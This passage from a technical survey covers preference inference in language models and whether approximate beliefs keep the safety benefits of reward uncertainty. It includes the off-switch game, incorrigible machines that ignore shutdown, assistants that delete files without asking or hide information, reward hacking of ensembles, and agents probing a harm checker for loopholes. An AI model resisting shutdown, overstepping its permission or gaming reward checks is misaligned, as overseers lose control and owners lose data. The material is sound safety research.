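Asking a trained model what a user prefers may not reveal how the model chooses its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues asked each Bayes-trained model to state the user's preferences, then calculated recommendations from the answers. These recommendations were right 72% of the time for Gemma and Llama, but only 36% of the time for Qwen, although Qwen's direct recommendations were right 68% of the time. Qwen's stated preferences were therefore a poor guide to how it made recommendations.

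### Conversations and daily logs

In practice, evidence about what people want is usually spread over many conversations, most of them about something else. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer preferences from such evidence, using 756 histories that each contain eight earlier conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. The user's preferences depend on the situation. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, who has objected to other approaches, but computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The user never states the preference directly but reveals it through feedback on the assistant's drafts. The model must then infer which preference applies to a new request.

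Kim and colleagues scored precision (how much of the model's answer was correct) and recall (how much of the true preference it included). The best of the ten models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49% and a recall of 65%. These rose to 70% and 85% when it received only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right evidence. They also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong situation.

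The models also did better when the relevant conversations came near the end of the history. This helped them when a user had changed her mind, but it would make an assistant worse at recalling something from months ago.

These models acted on a known preference much more easily than Gemma had in the flight task. When Kim and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 the user's preference, its responses scored 9.7 out of 10 for satisfying that preference, compared with 7.7 when the model had to infer it.

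This kind of inference is still difficult for current models. In November 2026, *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on records of the daily lives of 42 real people. The participants logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. About half of the roughly 440 events in each person's record were synthetic, written to fill gaps and include indirect clues.

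With four options per question, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model given only the full record scored 55.0%. When models were also given a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers, the best score was 73.2%.

Nobody can compute an exact posterior for these records, so the best possible score is unknown. Some preferences may leave no trace in a month of activities, and people might not answer every question the same way twice, so the remaining 45% are not necessarily errors in reasoning. Performance on such tasks can still improve, even without larger models. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters and a specialised memory method scored 62.9 on another test of implicit preferences, compared with 45.6 for GPT-5-Chat. With histories four times as long, their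 scores fell to 51.9 and 41.4.

### Letting the language model propose hypotheses

A designer can use a language model for only part of the inference and keep a list of hypotheses outside the model. The model generates hypotheses about what the person might want and rates how well each one fits the evidence, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this approach to choose questions. In the game Twenty Questions, where the model has to identify something from yes-or-no answers, their method works like this:

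1. The language model lists varied candidates that fit the answers so far. It then checks each one against every earlier answer, and the program drops a candidate if the model gives an observed answer a probability below 0.2. The remaining candidates get equal probability.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and candidate, the model estimates the probability of each answer, and the program calculates how much the question should reveal.
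4. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain.
5. It records the answer, keeps the candidates that still fit, and asks the model for more.

The expected information gain of a question x with answer y is

H[average of P(y | θ, x)] − average of H[P(y | θ, x)]

where H is entropy and both averages are over the candidates θ. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the program knew which candidate was correct.

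In an illustration by Choudhury and colleagues, a model tries to identify a person who could be Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy or Elvis Presley. Two of the five are European, so the answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of about 0.97 bits. The model's uncertainty about whether each candidate is European accounts for 0.17 bits, so the question provides 0.80 bits of information about who the person is. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of those would remain even if the model knew who the person was. That question provides only 0.01 bits, so it is nearly useless.

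Across six language models and three sets of 100 targets, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM without checking candidates against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
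| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without the second entropy term | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Checking the candidates made the largest difference. Without this step, models often proposed candidates that contradicted information they already had. In one game, GPT-4o mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the person was male.

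Choudhury and colleagues also tried a version that directly reads the model's beliefs about the target after each imagined answer. For a coherent Bayesian, this would give the same information gain as starting from the candidates and predicting the answers. With GPT-4o, it lowered the success rate from 93% to 70% when the target was an animal. The model was better at predicting the answer to a question about a known animal than at stating how likely each animal was, so its likelihoods were more useful than its posteriors.

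The method takes more computation than prompting. With Qwen 2.5 72B, 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting.

BED-LLM also helped in a task closer to value learning, where the questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a user's taste in films. The user was another language model playing one of 200 written profiles. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, a setup that better resembles questioning a real person.

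The resulting posterior is crude because every candidate that passes the check gets the same probability. In the kitchen example, a threshold of 0.2 would drop soup and give tea and coffee 50% each, although the correct probabilities are 39% for tea, 53% for coffee and 8% for soup.

BED-LLM also scores questions by how much information they are expected to yield, whether or not the answer would change what the assistant does. If an assistant in the drinks problem is 95% sure that a woman wants tea, asking her would still yield 0.29 bits of information on average, although the best plan is to bring the tea without asking.

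### Goals that are not on a list

In most assistance games, θ comes from a fixed set of possibilities. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) instead use a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can change during the conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it should contain no dairy. The researchers call exact inference in this setting intractable and do not claim that their own method is optimal or converges.

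In a method called GOOD, a language model proposes sets of goals after each exchange, removes those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest. One version ranks them by asking the model which set in each of many pairs is more likely and recording the wins and losses. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, GOOD produced behaviour that matched simulated users' wishes better than the behaviour produced by methods without explicit goals.

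Win rates from pairwise comparisons can rank sets of goals, but they don't give the posterior probability of each set. Suppose three sets have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If the model always picks the more probable set in a pair, the first set wins all its comparisons, the second wins half and the third wins none. The model would produce the same results if the probabilities were 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. An assistant that had only the win rates could not tell whether it was nearly certain or should ask a question.

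Other researchers combine proposals with a more explicit likelihood. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers goals from both actions and ambiguous instructions by enumerating every possibility. Enumeration stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands, and the paper suggests using language models to propose commands worth considering. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models how people guess each other's goals in a similar way. The model samples plausible goals from surface cues, then uses Bayesian inverse planning to check how well each one explains the behaviour.

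These hybrids consider only a few hypotheses instead of summing over all of them. They work when the language model can propose the right goal, or one close to it, based on what people usually want. The hardness results still apply. In the party example, no language model can be relied on to quickly propose a set of tastes that explains a woman's choices. The hybrids also assign zero probability to any goal the model never proposes.

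### Good priors and weak updates

The experiment with real flight users suggests that pretraining teaches models what people typically want. The original models performed well from the start, even though they did not improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to most people wanting similar things, such as cheaper flights, so a model can do well by guessing what a typical person would choose. Some of the models did well enough this way that training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses brought no clear advantage.

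The simulated users show the weakness of relying on prior expectations, because unusual tastes were as common among them as ordinary ones. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between the user's weights and the model's prior expectations. This effect almost disappeared after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. An assistant that relies on its prior will do well on average but keep failing people with unusual preferences, whom it most needs to learn about.

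Pretrained models therefore perform only part of amortized preference inference. They have learned a useful prior over what people want, and often a usable likelihood, but the models in the flight task updated poorly on an individual's choices. An hour of training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations brought small models close to the Bayesian answer when choosing among a few options with few features, and some of the improvement carried over to shopping. For preferences that show up over weeks of ordinary life, the best current models do much better than chance, but without an exact posterior to compare against, nobody can say how close they come to what the evidence supports. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian training would also help larger models, as do Tsvilodub and colleagues.

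## Whether approximate beliefs keep the safety benefits

Researchers proposed reward uncertainty to guard against mistakes more serious than a flight assistant misjudging someone's tastes. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask before it acts and to let them switch it off. An approximation that distorts the machine's beliefs can remove that reason, because it depends on those beliefs.

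### Why an uncertain machine lets people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that could take an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action only if U is at least zero, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without her, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. If E[U] is positive, the gain from waiting is

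E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)]

If E[U] is positive, the robot gains E[max(−U, 0)] by waiting for the human's decision, which is the average harm that she prevents. If E[U] is negative, it gains E[max(U, 0)], the average benefit from good actions that it would have abandoned. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks U could have either sign, so it has no reason to disable its off switch. The argument works because her decision is evidence about U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would gain the robot nothing.

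People sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose an action is worth 1 or −1, the robot believes with probability p that it is good, and the human decides correctly with probability h. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth h + p − 1 and acting is worth 2p − 1, so a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if h is greater than p, meaning that the human is more likely to be right than the robot is. This is sometimes the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is certain of its own judgement will not defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

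### What an overconfident posterior costs

An assistant is considering whether to delete a folder of old files. Deleting them is worth 1 to the owner if she no longer needs them and −1 if she does. The exact posterior probabilities of these two cases are 0.6 and 0.4. The assistant can ask her first, and she will answer correctly, but the interruption is worth −0.05 to her.

With the exact posterior, asking is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and deleting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the assistant asks. If an approximation changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, asking appears to be worth 0.94 and deleting 0.98, so the assistant deletes the folder. The true expected value of deleting is still 0.2, so the approximation has lowered her expected value by 0.35.

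Most errors in the posterior would have caused no loss, because the assistant asks whenever its estimated probability that she needs the files is between 0.05 and 0.95. An approximation could therefore be badly wrong without changing what the assistant does. The whole loss of 0.35 occurs when the estimate falls below 0.05.

When mistakes are more serious, the assistant needs to be more accurate about unlikely outcomes. If deleting files she needs were worth −50, the assistant should ask whenever the probability that she needs them is above 0.001. Suppose the true probability is 0.01 but the approximation gives 0.0005. The error is less than one percentage point, but because of it the assistant deletes the folder, which is worth 0.49 on average, when asking is worth 0.94. An error this small would hardly change an average measure of accuracy.

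A very uncertain machine would ask about everything, so making every machine very uncertain would not solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Approximations that are too confident

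A point estimate, which puts all the probability on one reward function, is the extreme case. If the assistant uses only the most probable hypothesis about the folder, it becomes certain that the owner doesn't need the files, so it sees no benefit in asking. Posterior sampling can have the same effect even when the posterior is exact, because the assistant plans as if the sampled hypothesis were true.

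Treating related features as independent can be just as harmful, and the error is harder to notice. Suppose the folder holds 100 files from one project, so the owner needs either all of them or none. Each file contributes 0.01 or −0.01 to the value of deleting the folder. An approximation that treats the files as independent can give each one the correct probability of being unneeded, 0.6, and give deleting the folder the correct expected value, 0.2. But if the files were independent, the good and bad deletions would nearly always balance out to a small gain, so the approximation puts the probability of a net loss at about 2%, when the true probability is 40%. Under the approximation, asking whether to delete the folder would prevent an average loss of less than 0.001, so the assistant doesn't ask, and again loses 0.35.

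AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, treats blocks as independent in this way, but its game has no action for asking questions. Assuming independence can also make a machine too uncertain if the features it treats as independent would cancel out.

Variational methods differ widely in quality. AVRIL's intervals were far too narrow, and it was also poor at selecting which demonstrations to request. When Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose where each new demonstration started, learning with AVRIL stalled after ten requests, while QVIRL did almost as well as sampling from the true posterior.

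A trained network can be overconfident when the evidence is unfamiliar. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the probability that a partly finished solution will lead to the right answer. Without correction, these models consistently overestimated this probability. The paper's own method largely removed the bias, but standard corrections did poorly on competition problems unlike those used to fit them. Language models also often update too little on new evidence, which leaves them overconfident when their prior was too confident.

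### Reward models and ensembles

The reward models behind chatbots usually have no posterior. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that standard training produces only a point estimate. It adds uncertainty afterwards by fitting a bell curve around the estimate for the last part of the network, which has about 512 parameters.

Another common remedy is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on top of the same language model with the same data. Their scores differed substantially, by more than a constant offset, so relying on a single score would miss this uncertainty.

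*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: two kinds of ensemble, a method that switches off parts of the network at random, and one with a Bayesian final layer. It measures calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives and how often it is right. For example, if a model is 90% sure about a group of comparisons and agrees with people on 82% of them, the gap is 0.08. All the methods had calibration errors below 0.1, and none was best in every setting. Improvements diminished as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

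These are fairly good results, but an error just under 0.1 could still matter in the folder example, where the assistant stops asking when the probability of harm falls below 0.05. *RewardUQ* also tested the models on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas training a chatbot to get high scores favors outputs that the reward model overrates. Calibration on ordinary outputs may not carry over to those. According to *Helping or Herding?* (2023), ensembles reduce this exploitation but fail when all their members make similar errors.

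Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement between models cannot reveal errors they share. Suppose every model in an ensemble overrates long answers by one point. Their scores would be the same if long answers were one point better, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart. An assistant that asks only when its models disagree would not ask in either case. Adding models does not help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training against it leads to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

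If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Afrin and Shihab found that four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the errors against another learned model, and its mistakes look like an error that all the others share.

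A separate test used up to five models to choose the best of 32 answers to maths problems. The full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. Penalising answers on which the models disagreed did not clearly improve on the plain average. The test was small, and the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so stronger models might give different results.

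### Errors that exact computation would not repair

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the machine calculates the value of the risky option as 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky option whatever it believes about θ, so the human cannot change its decision by giving it information, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases, the program is faulty and θ is 1, so the machine receives −50. These cases lower its expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the 2 it can earn at best.

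This machine may have computed its posterior over θ perfectly. The error is in its model of how θ determines the reward, and Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

A wrong model of the human can also lead the assistant to act when it should ask. Suppose the folder's owner answers questions correctly 95% of the time, but the assistant believes the figure is 55%. Its posterior about the files is exact and gives a 60% probability that she doesn't need them. Because it trusts its own judgement more than hers, it deletes them without asking, for an expected value of 0.2. Asking would have had an expected value of 0.50, even after accounting for her mistakes and the interruption.

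More computation can help distinguish computational error from misspecification. If drawing more samples or training a larger network changes the answer, the original error was at least partly computational. A misspecified model gives the same wrong answer however precisely the machine computes it. Tests on simulated people are unlikely to reveal misspecification if the simulation and the machine make the same assumptions. The simulated experts in Bajgar and colleagues' calibration test followed the Boltzmann model that the methods assumed, so the results show how well each method computes the posterior but not whether the model describes people.

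Even a correct model does not guarantee that a machine will accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can learn what the human wants in another way, it might disable its off switch, learn that way, and then decide. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should. One is that the human never asks it to shut down unnecessarily, and another is that the agent knows everything the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can make an agent that simply maximises expected reward meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every POMDP of a certain class. That class includes problems where the agent can tamper with its own reward.

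An assistant with exact beliefs may also withhold information. Emmons and colleagues show that if a person follows the Boltzmann model and would make more mistakes with complete information, the best assistant may hide some of it to make her decision easier. If the assistant underestimates her, it could hide information she would have used well.

Carey argues that full Bayesian reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, so designers will have to rely on heuristics, any of which may contain errors. Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code. In the example, a machine hard-coded to obey the shutdown instruction would let the human get 0.9 on average, because she could order the safe option and switch the machine off if it disobeyed. But this protection fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the shutdown instruction works.

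### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action before an AI system takes it. The checker has a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives the action a probability of causing harm. It uses the highest probability from any plausible theory, rather than the average, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

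The checker ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory on its list of plausible ones if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm given by any theory on the list is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds even if the data are not independent.

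In the folder example, suppose the two hypotheses began with equal probabilities. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.025, so let it be 0.02. The guarantee applies only to the exact posterior, under which the hypothesis that the owner needs the files has a probability of 0.4. That hypothesis stays on the list, so the checker blocks the deletion. Under the overconfident posterior, its probability is 0.01, so it drops off the list and the checker allows the deletion.

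The required α also becomes very small when there are many theories. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely theories, it would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The list could then be enormous, and a few implausible theories could block almost everything. Bengio and colleagues say that finding the list is much harder than approximating the posterior.

A test of the method used a game with ten options and 1,024 hypotheses, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. With a small α, the checker rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a checker that used the average probability of harm. The method therefore showed no clear practical advantage, even on a problem small enough for exact inference.

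For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, which is also central to Bengio's Scientist AI programme. The programme aims to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could act as a check on other systems. Like other uses of amortized inference, the programme depends on the relevant problems having structure that a network can learn.

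The approximation also has to withstand an agent that is looking for its errors. Bengio and colleagues list preventing an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem. If a checker wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that submits a thousand independent harmful proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

### Planning for the worst cases

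Risk-averse planning makes a machine cautious without requiring a guarantee for every action. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduce a method called BROIL, which chooses the policy that maximises

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases)

The averages are over reward functions drawn from the posterior. The "worst cases" might be the 5% of these under which the policy does worst, and λ controls how much weight they get. A linear programme finds the best policy in polynomial time, and Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Maximising the fifth-percentile reward instead of the average below it would be NP-hard.

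In one test by Brown and colleagues, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, and neglecting an old machine usually cost little but occasionally cost a great deal. The policy with the best average result never replaced anything, while the most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions and counted the worst 1% as the worst cases, so the cautious policy depended on only 20 samples.

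BROIL plans for a fixed posterior, so it can make an assistant hold back but gives it no reason to ask. With the exact posterior for the folder, deleting the files is worth −1 in the worst 5% of cases, so BROIL leaves them alone unless λ is above five sixths. The overconfident posterior gives only a 1% chance that she needs the files. Deleting them is then worth 0.6 on average in the worst 5% of cases, and BROIL deletes them whatever the value of λ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) likewise notes that in cautious chatbot training, a pessimistic reward is only as informative as the posterior it is based on. It adds that standard reward-model training harms calibration because it treats a preference that someone is 51% sure of like one they are 99% sure of.

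Bajgar and colleagues used grid worlds to test how much cautious planning helps with approximate posteriors. For each method, they compared an ordinary policy, which maximises average reward, with a cautious one, which maximises reward in the worst tenth of cases under that method's posterior. Random behaviour scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior for the worst-tenth scores.

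| Method | True reward, ordinary policy | True reward, cautious policy | Worst tenth, ordinary policy | Worst tenth, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75 | 76 | 60 | 62 |
| QVIRL | 71 | 67 | 49 | 50 |
| AVRIL | −22 | 37 | −86 | 14 |

Caution helped AVRIL most, although its cautious policy was still much worse than the ordinary policies of the other two methods. QVIRL's intervals were well calibrated overall, but planning for the worst cases barely improved its performance in those cases and slightly lowered its true reward.
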